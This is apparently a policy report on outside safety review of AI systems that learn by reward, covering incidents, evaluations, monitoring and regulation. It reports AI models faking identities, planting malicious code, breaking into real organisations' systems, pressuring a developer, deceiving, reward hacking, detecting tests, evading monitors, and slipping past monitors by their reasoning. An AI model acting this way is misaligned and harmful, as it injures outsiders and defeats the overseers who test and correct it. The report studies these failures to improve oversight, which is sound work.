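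Anthropic then built a simulated exercise that could be solved only by going outside the permitted systems. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action, such as faking an identity or planting malicious code, in 82% of runs. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so in 31% and 33%. These figures do not measure how often the models would misbehave in ordinary use, because the program running the exercise was designed to provoke them. In every harmful run, the model had also correctly described its surroundings as at least partly fake.

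The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had meanwhile seen similar behaviour in its own security tests of Mythos 5, for which it had deliberately given the model internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people or organisations in 9 of 43 runs. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) describes one case in which the model used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code.

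XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about why newer models behave better. One explanation is better training. The other is that the newer models detect when they are being tested, in which case the improvement might disappear in real use, as we would expect from Cohen and colleagues' argument about tests.

### A model that OpenAI held back

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI said it would delay GPT-6.1 Astra, which was planned for October. Its own researchers had raised concerns, according to the Associated Press's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (2026). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". It pursued its tasks more persistently than before, and the company had to weigh the value of that persistence against the risk that the model would do things nobody had authorised. The journalist Jasper Jackson wrote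 in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (2026) that the model had also scored poorly on alignment tests and was more prone to deception than earlier models.

By then OpenAI had given alignment tests more influence over whether a model could be used than they had in 2025. Its safety overview for GPT-6 Astra, the previous model, describes an alignment evaluation that can block a model even from internal use. This fits the promise OpenAI made after the GPT-4o update, though no public account attributes the decision on GPT-6.1 to it.

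The tests also covered more, partly because earlier models had failed in ways that nobody had tested for. In July, OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) described failures that existing tests had missed and that appeared only when some staff used a model built for long tasks. OpenAI had paused access, turned the failures into new tests, and restored limited access after further training and better monitoring. By early September, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) included tests of whether the model obeyed restrictions, deceived users about its code, or exploited a weakness left as bait. It also included alignment tests by AISI and by Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation. OpenAI therefore already knew to look for the faults that stopped GPT-6.1, which were deception and exceeding its limits.

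Public pressure may have contributed too. OpenAI had paused training the week before, after its agents entered government websites without permission, and AI executives were due to meet President Trump the day after the announcement. A company in that position has more reason to be cautious, so the same test results might not have stopped a release a year earlier.

Nobody can tell how much harm, if any, OpenAI prevented by holding back GPT-6.1. OpenAI published the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) on 17 November, seven weeks after announcing the delay. If GPT-6.2 was in effect the replacement, the decision set OpenAI back by weeks rather than years. The case shows that a review can stop a model from being released. It is not evidence that reviews find misspecified rewards, because OpenAI has not publicly traced the bad behaviour to a particular reward.

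### Who can stop a release?

In all three cases the company made the final decision, as it does in OpenAI's formal process for the most severe risks. Under the April 2025 *Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leaders can accept or reject the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees the decision. The reviewers can advise against a release, but the leaders who decide also have commercial reasons to go ahead.

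Jackson credited OpenAI for holding back GPT-6.1 but argued that a private company should not decide whether a potentially dangerous product reaches the public. The argument is strongest for harms to outsiders, such as the organisations that the Claude models broke into. Those organisations had not agreed to any test and had no say in how Anthropic ran it.

A veto would not be enough, however, because the outsider also has to know what to object to. Before Mythos 5 was released, METR, a nonprofit that studies whether developers could lose control of AI agents, ran the model on 38 of its hardest software tasks and received a small amount of extra information from Anthropic (METR, 2026). It judged that the model probably could not fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks, and said that a more confident assessment would need more time, tests and information. Because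 these tests measured what the model could do, not whether it would exceed its limits, METR would have had no evidence of the behaviour that later worried Anthropic, even if it had had the power to stop the release.

Access has since improved. Anthropic has agreed to let METR investigate the four incidents for at least eight weeks, see records from outside the period when the incidents occurred, and talk to employees, who may share confidential information. METR does not appear to have published its findings yet. Abdullahi (2026), in *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access*, reported in October that METR researchers would get the same kind of access to internal systems as employees, and noted that this raises questions about independence. Reviewers who work inside a company can see much more, but they depend on the company's willingness to keep them there.

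It also matters who controls whether a review is published. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed Anthropic's August risk report for METR, using that report alone. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it, but it made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* found that an earlier Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because it relied on a staff survey that provided little evidence about the overall risk. So the veto has not prevented METR from criticizing Anthropic, but readers would not necessarily learn of a review that a company had blocked.

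Independent testers can also be careless. An outside partner mistakenly gave the Claude models internet access, and Anthropic had relied almost entirely on the partner's settings for protection. Anthropic now asks outside security testers to confirm before every test that the environment is sealed, to check that the exercise has a solution, and to run a monitor that ends any run in which the model leaves the permitted systems. Testers should also tell the model that it must not use the internet, rather than that there is no internet. If they say there is no internet and the model finds a connection, it has reason to think that what it finds online is part of the exercise.

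Inside a company, even a correct warning can fail if the person who receives it can dismiss it. Anthropic uses automated monitors to find training tasks that reward cheating, but human reviewers sometimes dismissed valid warnings as false alarms, which left flawed tasks in use for longer. By spring 2026, the company was producing new tasks faster than it could check them. In April it stopped all changes for about a month, flagged more than 10% of the tasks in use, and reinstated the flagged tasks only after their owners had fixed them.

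Anthropic's clearest success in catching reward hacking also came during training. In February 2026, staff noticed that Claude Mythos Preview was writing notes to "the reviewer" in its code, even on tasks that mentioned no reviewer, and adding excessive caveats to its answers to exploit a reward for honesty. Anthropic discarded three days of training, changed the tasks and resumed from an earlier version of the model. The staff who spotted the problem could interrupt training, and they were examining how the model earned its reward as well as the finished product.

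### How well do reviewers detect problems?

One of the three reviews stopped a release, but the share of dangerous models that reviews catch can't be estimated from these cases because other catches and misses may be unknown. If companies had caught 20 other failures without reporting them, the share caught would be 21 out of 23, or 91%. If 20 released models had faults that nobody has found, it would be 1 out of 23, or 4%. All three cases also involve language models from two large companies, so they are of little help to someone deploying a heating controller. They also don't show whether early consultation works, because the reviews in the table examined models that the companies had already trained.

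There is little direct evidence on how well outside reviewers find dangerous behaviour. AISI's test of Mythos 5 is the best example of success. If the model misbehaves in 21% of runs (9 of 43), a tester who repeats the same exercise ten times under the right conditions has about a 90% chance of seeing the misbehaviour at least once. Those conditions included a live internet connection, which is also why the test affected real people.

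Outside reviewers can also reach a reassuring conclusion because the company has not found its own failures. In March 2026, METR (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the risk of Claude Opus 4.6 substantially contributing to a catastrophe through misaligned actions was very low but not negligible. METR added that it would have been less confident if the model had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. An early version of the model had broken into another organisation's system in January, but Anthropic did not discover this until August, so no reviewer could have considered it in March. The break-in was relevant evidence, though it might not have changed METR's conclusion, because it was far from a catastrophe and did not happen in public use.

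Automated reviewers have a different weakness, in that a model's written reasoning can mislead them. When Anthropic ran one of its monitors on the records of the incidents, it flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because the model's reasoning led it to treat everything as simulated. When Anthropic removed the reasoning and showed the monitor only the instructions, the actions and their results, it flagged about 50%. The reasoning had the opposite effect in the internal research model's incident, which the monitor caught only because the model had noticed and described the harm it was causing. A reviewer who relies on a model's explanations will tend to catch the models that disclose what they are doing.

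Developers can measure how well reviewers detect faults by giving them a model with a known fault, such as Anthropic's deliberately mistrained version of Opus 4.8. That model attacked the simulated Hugging Face in 38% of runs, so a tester would have about a 91% chance of seeing an attack in five runs. Mythos 5 never attacked in the same exercise, although it had already broken into a real company's database. A reviewer who used only that exercise would have approved Mythos 5, but would have seen severe harm in four runs out of five with the capture-the-flag exercise.

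## At what point should developers consult?

By the time a company tests a finished model, its developers have chosen the reward, the training data and the tools the model may use. They can still decide not to release it, as OpenAI did with GPT-6.1 Astra, but most other changes require retraining it. Developers who consult researchers earlier have more choices, but they know less about how the system will behave.

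### What developers can still change

| Moment | What developers can still change | Evidence available |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the reward | What the reward measures, which sensors to buy, whether to use RL at all | Known failures of similar systems, calculations by hand |
| Before training touches real systems | Network access, limits on exploration, ways to stop the system | Simulated runs |
| Before release | Whether to release, to whom, and with what restrictions | Tests of the trained policy |
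| Before online learning begins | Which user behaviour counts as reward, and the tests each new version must pass | Real users' responses to a fixed policy |
| After a change to the reward, its data or the system's powers | The change itself, or whether to reverse it | Records of the system in use |

While the reward for the landlord's heating controller is still a formula on paper, the designers can change it in an afternoon to use measured temperature instead of complaints. They can also decide to put a sensor in every bedroom before anyone buys equipment. Suppose the extra sensors cost $40 a flat during the first installation but $150 if the installers have to come back. For 500 flats, that is $20,000 or $75,000. But at the start the designers can only suspect that tenants will give up complaining. A trial with real tenants would show whether they do, and how quickly.

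Safety engineers face the same trade-off. In *Safety-driven early concept analysis and development* (2015), an MIT thesis on aerospace systems, Fleming notes that traditional hazard analysis methods work best late in development. A consultant who sees only a plan therefore has to rely on patterns from other systems.

Developers need some advice before training involves real systems, since ROME mined cryptocurrency while still in training. If a system will keep learning after release, running its first version unchanged for a few weeks would give developers a baseline for comparing later versions.

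Changes after release can invalidate a good safety review. *Integrating Safety into System Engineering*, a book chapter by the safety engineer Nancy Leveson, warns that safe designs often become unsafe when a change in the system or its surroundings breaks an assumption of the original analysis. OpenAI changed GPT-4o's reward directly when it added users' ratings, but new data can also break an assumption. If the landlord's reward still counted complaints and the landlord launched an app that made complaining easier, complaints could rise without any flat getting colder. Giving a system new powers can also make it unsafe. For example, a controller that takes over the hot water as well as the radiators could scald someone.

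### How much do early decisions settle?

Safety engineers have recommended early analysis for decades, partly because of accidents in American missile programmes that lacked it. In the 1950s, according to Leveson's *An Introduction to System Safety* (2013), each engineer on these programmes was responsible for the reliability of one component, and nobody was specifically responsible for the safety of the whole system. Within 18 months of the Atlas F fleet becoming operational, four of its 71 missiles had blown up in their silos. Investigators traced a large share of the early losses to faults in design, operations and management, many of which arose where components met. The Minuteman missile then became the first weapon with a formal safety programme in its contract.

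Leveson also gives the often-quoted figure that engineers make 70 to 90% of safety-related design decisions during concept development, requirements and architecture, but she cites no source. In slides for a 2015 engineering conference, *Integrating Systems Safety into Systems Engineering during Concept Development*, Fleming and Leveson put the share at 80% and credited it to a 1984 work by Frola and Miller. The figure is therefore a defence-world estimate more than 40 years old, and the works that repeat it do not explain how the decisions were counted.

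Even an accurate count of early safety decisions would be a poor measure of risk. If engineers make 80 of a system's 100 safety decisions early, one of the other 20 may still cause an accident. Leveson's version also includes architecture in the early phases, so a developer can't use the figure to decide whether to consult in the first week or the sixth month.

Research on construction deaths starts from accidents instead of decisions. *Enhancing Safety Before Breaking Ground* (Occupational Health & Safety, 2008) reports that a European foundation reviewed fatal accidents and attributed about 60% of them to decisions made before work reached the site. That is better evidence, but the magazine calls it an initial attempt, and the 60% includes poor organisation of the work as well as poor design. The reviewers also knew how each accident had happened. Someone who knows that a worker fell through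 a skylight can easily blame the architect's drawing, but might not have noticed the danger in the drawing beforehand.

The evidence supports the more modest claim that removing a hazard from a design usually costs less than adding protection to a finished product, but it doesn't give developers a percentage to use in calculations. The advantage of starting early may be smaller for a reward function than for a missile, because software is easier to change. Cursor, for example, corrected its coding model's reward while people were using the model. But sensors, contracts with users and a training run that costs millions of dollars are harder to replace.

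### Reviews before research begins

Some universities and funders review the ethics of research before they release the money, which gives more direct evidence about early advice. Stanford University's Ethics and Society Review began in 2020. Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues (2021), in *ESR*, describe how it works:

1. Researchers who apply to one of the university's AI funding programmes submit a statement of the risks to society and of what they will do about them.
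2. The programme chooses the proposals it wants to fund.
3. At least two academics read each one and score their concern from 1 to 5. The researchers see the comments but not the score.
4. The panel meets to discuss the most worrying proposals, and either recommends funding or asks the researchers to respond.
5. The programme releases the money once the process is complete.

In early versions, researchers tended to name a risk and then argue it was unlikely. The organisers responded by requiring specific design decisions to reduce each risk.

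The panel reviewed 41 proposals in its first year. It asked the researchers for a response on all six large proposals and 10 of the 35 small ones, and eventually supported every project. One large proposal was for AI tutors, which the researchers had not yet built. The panel pointed out that a system rewarded for keeping students engaged could earn the most reward by concentrating on those most likely to stay and neglecting poorer students, who drop out more often.

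This is close to the conversation Holtman recommended in 2020, although the panel was asked to consider ethics, not reward hacking, and its members came from fields such as philosophy, medicine, sociology and computer science. The researchers replied that they already aimed to answer such questions, and promised to work with experts in educational equity. The panel accepted this promise without requiring them to change the reward.

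Bernstein and colleagues surveyed the leaders of the 35 small projects, and 23 replied. Of these, 58% said the review had influenced their project's design, as did 67% of those whom the panel had asked to respond. If everyone who didn't reply would have said no, the overall share would be about 38%. The survey also had no baseline, and a few researchers had applied partly because they liked the idea of the review. Leaders could report that the review had influenced their design whether they had added a paragraph or adopted a new method.

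By November 2024 the scheme had reviewed more than 160 proposals worth over $67 million, according to Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (Stanford HAI, 2024). In a submission to the US National Science Foundation, the people who run the scheme listed the risks they see most often in the institute's projects: bias in 80%, deliberate misuse in 61%, and harm from errors by the tool or model in 34%. The list did not include misspecified rewards. Many of the projects probably don't use RL, but the panel may also miss reward problems that a safety researcher would look for.

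The European Union's ethics reviews give a better idea of how much applicants overlook. *Ethics issues identified by applicants and ethics experts in Horizon 2020* (Buljan, Pina and Marušić, 2021) covers 4,936 research proposals that passed ethics review only on conditions. Applicants identified about 8,000 issues in these proposals, and the experts about 18,300. In the physical sciences and engineering, the experts found more than three times as many. The study left out the 42% of proposals that passed without conditions, where applicants and experts presumably agreed more often, so the gap across all proposals is smaller. Most of the issues concerned matters such as personal data and work outside the EU, which applicants may miss for different reasons than designers miss a loophole.

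Even when experts review a project early, researchers may not have to address their concerns until later. In the study, more than 99% of the experts' requirements for fellowships and training networks were due after the researchers had signed the grant agreement, compared with 26% for European Research Council grants.

Late reviews seem to change research much less. *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review* (Nishi, Laprevotte et al., 2026) studied papers that reviewers for the ICLR conference had flagged for ethical concerns. By the time of review, researchers had usually collected their data and finished most of their experiments. The study compared the original and publicly resubmitted versions of 446 papers that had been rejected or withdrawn.

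| Change after the ethics flag | Papers |
|---|---|
| None related to the concern | 217 |
| Mainly the wording | 153 |
| Methods, procedures or both | 76 |

Only 17% had changed the research itself as a result. Authors sometimes made concessions while reviewers could still raise their scores, then dropped them after the paper was rejected. Nishi and colleagues recommend an ethics review before researchers collect data, and would require authors to disclose earlier ethics flags when they resubmit.

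The difference between Stanford's 58% and the conference's 17% does not isolate the effect of early review. Timing probably explains some of it, and power over funding probably explains some of the rest, since the Stanford panel could hold up funding while conference reviewers lose all influence once they reject a paper. The figures were also collected differently. Stanford's comes from researchers' own accounts, while Nishi and colleagues read the papers, and the study of resubmissions could not count authors who gave up a project because of a flag.

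Early approval can also become a formality. Dawson, Lignou and colleagues (2019), in *Why research ethics should add retrospective review*, argue that it has for some researchers, and that someone should also review what they did afterwards. A developer could likewise ask the consultant to return after the first months of use.

### Predicting when reward hacking will start

A consultant who finds a loophole before training still has to guess whether the system will exploit it. In *SimHack* (October 2026), Deng, Bie and Ponomareva tried to reduce that guesswork with a forecast. They studied language models learning to solve programming problems with one of two deliberate loopholes. The model could either write its own version of the program that tested its answers, or memorise the answers to a few visible examples instead of solving the problem.

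They forecast the *onset* of reward hacking, the first training step at which at least half of the model's attempts are hacks. The onset depends on what they call the *recipe*: the starting model, the order of the problems, and settings such as the number of attempts per problem. A model that hacks more often before training does not necessarily reach the onset sooner.

SimHack keeps three probabilities for each problem: that the next attempt will be correct, a hack or something else. At each simulated step it draws some attempts at random and updates the probabilities. In simplified form,

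new weight = α × current probability + β

and dividing each weight by the sum of all three turns them back into probabilities. The factor α strengthens or weakens an existing habit. The term β adds the effect of other problems, since a successful hack on one can make hacks on another more likely.

Suppose the probabilities are 30% correct, 2% hack and 68% other, α is 1.1, 1.5 and 0.95 respectively, and β adds 0.01 to the hack. The weights become 0.33, 0.04 and 0.646, so the chance of a hack nearly doubles to 3.9% in one step. The real program learns α and β from earlier training runs and works on a transformed version of the probabilities.

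Deng and colleagues recorded 325 training runs under 33 recipes. For the main test, they fitted SimHack to ten runs of a model with 0.6 billion parameters, used it to forecast eight recipes for a model with 4 billion, and compared the forecasts with ten real runs of each recipe. The predicted median onset of hacking was off by 11.3% on average, or about 23 steps if hacking typically takes over at step 200. Estimates from five real runs of the same recipe were off by 23.5%. Five real runs can give a worse estimate because the onset varies widely between repeats, while SimHack simulated each recipe 100 times.

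One of the eight recipes had an error of exactly zero by both methods, probably because hacking never took over within the time allowed. In such cases, the study records the last step as the onset. The other seven recipes had an average error of 12.9%.

The forecasts also took little computing. The ten small runs took about 133 hours on a graphics processor, and a single run of the larger model takes about 49. Deng and colleagues used SimHack to choose four new orders for the problems, and in real training these delayed the onset of hacking by 96.6% on average compared with four ordinary orders. Starting with the easiest problems, which is common practice, led to hacking sooner than many of the alternatives did. Allowing more attempts at each problem could also make hacking start sooner.

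SimHack can forecast only hacks that somebody already knows how to detect, because it learns from labelled examples. Deng and colleagues tested it on two loopholes, one kind of task and two small models from the same family, and the new recipes drew on the same set of problems as the old ones. SimHack also needs several RL runs in the same environment, and in occupied flats those runs would already be a deployment. Its forecasts could help a consultant decide which known loophole to close first.

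### Which projects need a consultation?

Five questions separate most of the projects that need outside advice from those that don't.

1. Could the system cause harm that nobody can undo?
2. Could one fault affect many people?
3. Can the system's actions affect whatever produces its reward, such as a sensor, a test program or a user's opinions?
4. Will it keep learning after release?
5. Is it capable enough to find loopholes its designers would miss, or to recognise when someone is testing it?

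A sensible threshold is to consult if developers answer yes to the question about irreversible harm, or to any two of the other questions. This is a judgement, and nobody has tested it against a record of real failures.

| Project | Irreversible harm | Many people | Affects its reward | Keeps learning | Highly capable | Consult? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atari agent in a closed simulator | No | No | No | No | No | No |
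| Small office robot with a fixed policy | Unlikely | No | No | No | No | No |
| News recommender trained on clicks | Possibly | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Heating controller in 500 flats | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Coding agent with access to a company's files | Yes | Yes | Yes | Sometimes | Yes | Yes |

Researchers who train agents on game benchmarks in closed simulators and students who train one to balance a simulated pole don't need to consult, because a loophole wastes only computing time. The makers of a small office robot can run the simple checks of Knox and colleagues themselves and ask a coworker to review the reward. If the robot is heavy enough to injure somebody, it could do irreversible harm, and its makers should consult a safety researcher.

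The simulator has to actually be closed. A language-model agent whose sandbox may have a route to the internet doesn't belong in the same group as the Atari agent. The answers can also change when someone reuses the work. Developers who train a policy for a simulated robot arm don't need outside advice until somebody plans to load it into a real arm.

### How much is the advice worth?

The rule p × q × L > C, which compares the expected saving from consulting with its cost, also sets the most developers should spend on it. If there is a 5% chance of a serious flaw, a 30% chance that the advice fixes it in time, and the flaw would cause a loss of $2 million, they can justify spending up to 0.05 × 0.3 × $2,000,000 = $30,000.

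A later review changes this sum because fixes cost more, but reviewers can test the real system, which may make them better at finding flaws. Suppose a fix is almost free at the planning stage but costs $500,000 once the system is complete. A successful late review then saves only $1.5 million. With the same 30% chance of finding the flaw, it is worth $22,500, compared with $30,000 for the early review. If the late reviewers' chance is 40%, the two reviews are worth the same, and at 60% the late review is worth $45,000. This assumes that the system has done no harm before the late review, which may not be true if it trained on real equipment.

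The early consultation removes 30% of the flaws, leaving a 3.5% chance of one, so a late review after it is worth 0.035 × 0.6 × $1,500,000 = $31,500. Adding the $30,000 value of the early consultation makes the two together worth $61,500, more than either alone. The late review alone is worth $45,000, so a company that already plans a good one should value the early consultation at $16,500 instead of the full $30,000.

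L should include losses that fall on other people. If the landlord would pay only $200,000 of a $2 million loss and the tenants would bear the rest, a landlord who counts only the $200,000 will refuse to spend more than $3,000.

In older industries, safety work has often cost little compared with what it protects. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force System Safety Handbook* puts the contractor's part of the safety programme for the F-14 fighter at about $5 million over ten years, less than a third of the price of one aircraft. That spending would pay for itself if it had a one-in-three chance of saving a single plane. The handbook also says the actual payoff is hard to assess.

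The rule works much less well for harms that are rare and very large. Suppose a failure would cost $10 billion, advisers have a 30% chance of preventing it, and expert estimates of its probability range from one in ten million to one in ten thousand. The consultation is then worth between $300 and $300,000, so the decision to consult depends almost entirely on a probability that nobody knows.

A record without disasters is only weak evidence that the next deployment is safe. After 1,000 similar deployments without a disaster, the risk per deployment could still be about 0.3%, since there would be a 5% chance of seeing no disasters at that risk (0.997¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). At a 0.3% risk, the advice would be worth $9 million. Ruling out a risk of one in a million with the same confidence would take about three million deployments without a disaster, and each new generation of systems may differ too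 much from the last for the earlier record to apply.

Leveson adds that numerical estimates usually don't exist when engineers make the early decisions, and that calculations which omit design errors can make people complacent. In her example, NASA's Mars Polar Lander, each component worked as specified, but the craft was lost because signals from the landing legs interacted badly with the software that shut down the engines. If the engineers had known enough to estimate the probability of that sequence, they could have changed the software. For harms of this size, developers do better to base the decision to consult on whether the harm could be irreversible, and to use the cost rule only for smaller losses.

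### Systems that change every few hours

Developers who update a model every five hours, as Cursor does, produce almost 34 versions a week, so reviewers have to examine the update process instead of each version.

One part of that process is the rule that turns users' behaviour into reward. Reviewers should know what happens when data are missing, how much any one group of users can influence the model, and who may edit the rule. They should also ask for limits that no version of the model can change. The separate thermostat in the heated flats enforces such a limit, because it works the same way regardless of what the controller learned overnight.

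Developers should give alarms as much attention as limits. Suppose a coding model learns to avoid risky edits and makes 1% fewer edits with each update. A test that compares each version with the previous one, and allows a change of up to 2%, will approve every update. After 33 updates, or about a week, the model makes 28% fewer edits. Developers should therefore also compare each version with a fixed one that reviewers have examined, and return to that version automatically if the difference grows too large.

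Too many alarms are also a problem. If a team tracks 20 independent measures and each gives a false alarm for 1% of versions, about 18% of versions will set off at least one, which is six false alarms a week. Staff who investigate that many may start to dismiss real ones. Reviewers and developers have to agree in advance which alarms stop the updates by themselves and which only require checking the records.

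An alarm that worked well at first can also stop working. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) found that a monitor's accuracy before training poorly predicted how well it worked during training, because models learned to evade it. Developers should keep retesting their alarms, preferably with examples of bad behaviour they have not used in training.

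The developers also need to know when to call the reviewers back, and they can write this into a Reward Report. Gilbert and colleagues note that the right frequency of reviews depends on how vulnerable the setting is. The landlord's triggers would include a new reward formula, a new type of sensor, control over the hot water and any automatic return to an older version. Moving the controller from ordinary flats to a nursing home should also trigger a review. The code would stay the same, but 18°C, which is only uncomfortable for most tenants, could make a frail resident ill.

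## Which rules require an outside safety review?

The landlord with the learning heating controller could legally ignore all this advice. Most rules that require an outside review of an AI system apply either to a few companies with the most advanced models or to products that governments already regulated, such as medical devices. The rules differ in when the review happens and whether the reviewer can stop a release.

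### The most advanced models

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose a systemic risk. It presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses such a risk. Companies can show that they comply by following a code of practice. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), signing is voluntary. By April 2026, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI had signed the whole code, and xAI had signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta was not listed as a signatory.

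The code, as reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, requires signatories to have qualified independent evaluators test a model before its release, in addition to testing it themselves. The tests cover at least four risks: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and loss of control, which includes misalignment with human intent. Evaluators must have significant expertise in the risk they assess, so for loss of control the code comes close to requiring a safety researcher. Under the code, 20 business days is enough time for most tests.

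A company can do without outside evaluators if it searches early and finds nobody qualified, though it must then allow for the extra uncertainty, or if the new model is about as safe as an earlier one. For the second exemption, the new model must score no higher on tests of ability, and the company must neither foresee a new kind of risk nor know of any difference that would materially increase the danger. A changed reward can make a model behave worse without changing its abilities, so this exemption depends partly on what the developers have noticed.

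The evaluators cannot block a release. The company decides whether the risk is acceptable, using criteria it wrote itself, and promises not to proceed if it isn't. The European Commission, however, has been able to enforce the Act's rules for these models since August 2026, and Article 93 allows it to have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled.

The code also covers training, but less strictly. Companies run lighter tests at points they choose during development, and they don't have to involve outsiders. If a company deliberately changes a model after release, for example by training it further, and the change materially undermines its earlier case for safety, it must repeat the full assessment before releasing the change. A company that retrained such a model every five hours would not have to reassess every version, but it would have to notice when small changes had added up to a material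 one.

Three US states have passed similar laws. Two of them are California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027. Both require large developers to publish a safety framework, but neither requires an outsider to review the model or the framework. The law firm Akerman notes that neither state yet has a clear way to verify that a developer follows its own framework.

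Illinois went further with SB 315, which the state's House of Representatives passed by 110 votes to none, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*. Its main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations, according to Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026). The law takes effect at the start of 2027. From 1 January 2028, or 90 days after it first qualifies if that is later, a large developer must hire an independent auditor every year. The auditor checks whether the developer complies with the law and has adequate internal controls for doing so, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026).

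Checking whether a company followed its framework is different from looking for loopholes in a reward function. If the framework doesn't mention rewards, an auditor could find that the company fully complied without ever examining a reward function. The audit is also annual, regardless of when models are released. OpenAI published system cards for GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 about ten weeks apart, and at that pace a company could release five models between audits.

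The auditor can't stop any of them. Only the state's attorney general can enforce the law, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*. The main duties cover companies with at least $500 million in annual revenue, and $1 million is 0.2% of that. The damage to a company's reputation from a critical audit might hurt it more than the fine.

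### The White House accord

At federal level, companies have made promises instead. On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the Trump administration's term for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers:

1. Internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment.
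2. An internal team that checks whether the controls work.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator who also checks them.
4. An independent committee of the board that receives both sets of findings and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

The accord is more relevant to RL than the Illinois law because its first layer covers training and requires controls to keep models from entering computer systems in unintended ways, as several signatories' models had done. An auditor who took the accord seriously would have to ask how a company monitors its models during training.

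The companies have since agreed that each will form the internal team, hire the auditor and announce a timetable for the technical controls by 31 December 2026. Minimum standards for the controls are due by 31 January 2027. However, Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. The companies will only "aim" to have the board committees meet by the end of January, according to the White House wording quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

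The accord creates no legal duty. Mascellino reports that President Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. A separate June 2026 order invites developers to give national security agencies early access to their models. Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) notes that participation is also voluntary and that the order gives the government no power to approve or block a launch.

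| Rule | Outside review? | When | Can the reviewer block a release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | Yes, for companies that sign, with two exemptions | Before release and before some later changes | No |
| California SB 53 | No | – | – |
| New York RAISE Act | No | – | – |
| Illinois SB 315 | Yes, of compliance and internal controls | Every year from 2028 | No |
| White House accord | Yes, by voluntary promise | Companies hire auditors by 31 December 2026, with no date for findings | No |

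### Other systems that learn

The EU AI Act has one rule that directly addresses learning after release. Article 15 requires developers of high-risk systems that keep learning to reduce, as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs. Suppose a hiring program chooses whom to interview and learns from those interviews. If it starts by rejecting older applicants, it never gets data that could correct the mistake.

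This rule was due to start in August 2026, but EU legislators agreed to postpone it to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Even then it will not require developers to consult safety researchers, and most developers of systems on the list may assess their own compliance. The rule also covers only part of the problem of reward hacking, since a heating controller that learns to keep tenants who rarely complain cold may have no biased outputs in the usual sense. Heating flats is probably not a high-risk use under the Act anyway.

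Large recommender systems fall under a different EU law, the Digital Services Act. It requires the largest online platforms to assess the risks of their services, including their recommender systems, and to pay for an independent audit every year. Cooley compares these yearly audits with the Illinois audits. A news app with a few thousand users doesn't have these duties, even if it changes its users' tastes in the same way.

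Medical devices have much stricter rules. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) must clear or approve most devices that could seriously harm a patient before anyone may sell them. Each update to a device that learns could in principle need a new application, so in 2022 Congress allowed *predetermined change control plans*. In such a plan, the manufacturer describes the changes it expects to make, how it will develop and test each one, and their benefits and risks. If the FDA accepts the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without applying again. Other changes that could significantly affect safety still need a new application.

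The FDA therefore reviews the update process instead of each version. The plan also has legal force, which a Reward Report does not.

Fully automated road vehicles in the EU also need approval before they can be sold. Under Regulation 2022/1426, the manufacturer has to show a national authority how it manages hazards, and the authority or a testing organisation working for it checks the evidence and tests the vehicle. The regulation covers how the vehicle behaves and how the manufacturer controls risk, but it doesn't require anyone to read the reward function, so a car trained with a reward that barely penalises crashes could pass if it drove well in the tests.

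### How the rules apply to three developers

The following three developers are hypothetical. A frontier lab with $2 billion in revenue has signed the EU code and the White House accord, and plans to add users' ratings to its model's reward. A manufacturer is building an insulin pump that learns how each patient responds. A firm with 12 employees sells a warehouse robot that is rewarded for each parcel it delivers and keeps learning faster routes.

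The lab could add the ratings without asking any outsider. Under the EU code, outside evaluators would test the finished model. The code's list of information to give them includes training data and earlier test results but does not mention the reward. The evaluators would also concentrate on the four named risks. Flattery like the GPT-4o update's might not count as harmful manipulation, which the code describes as strategic and aimed at large populations or important decision-makers.

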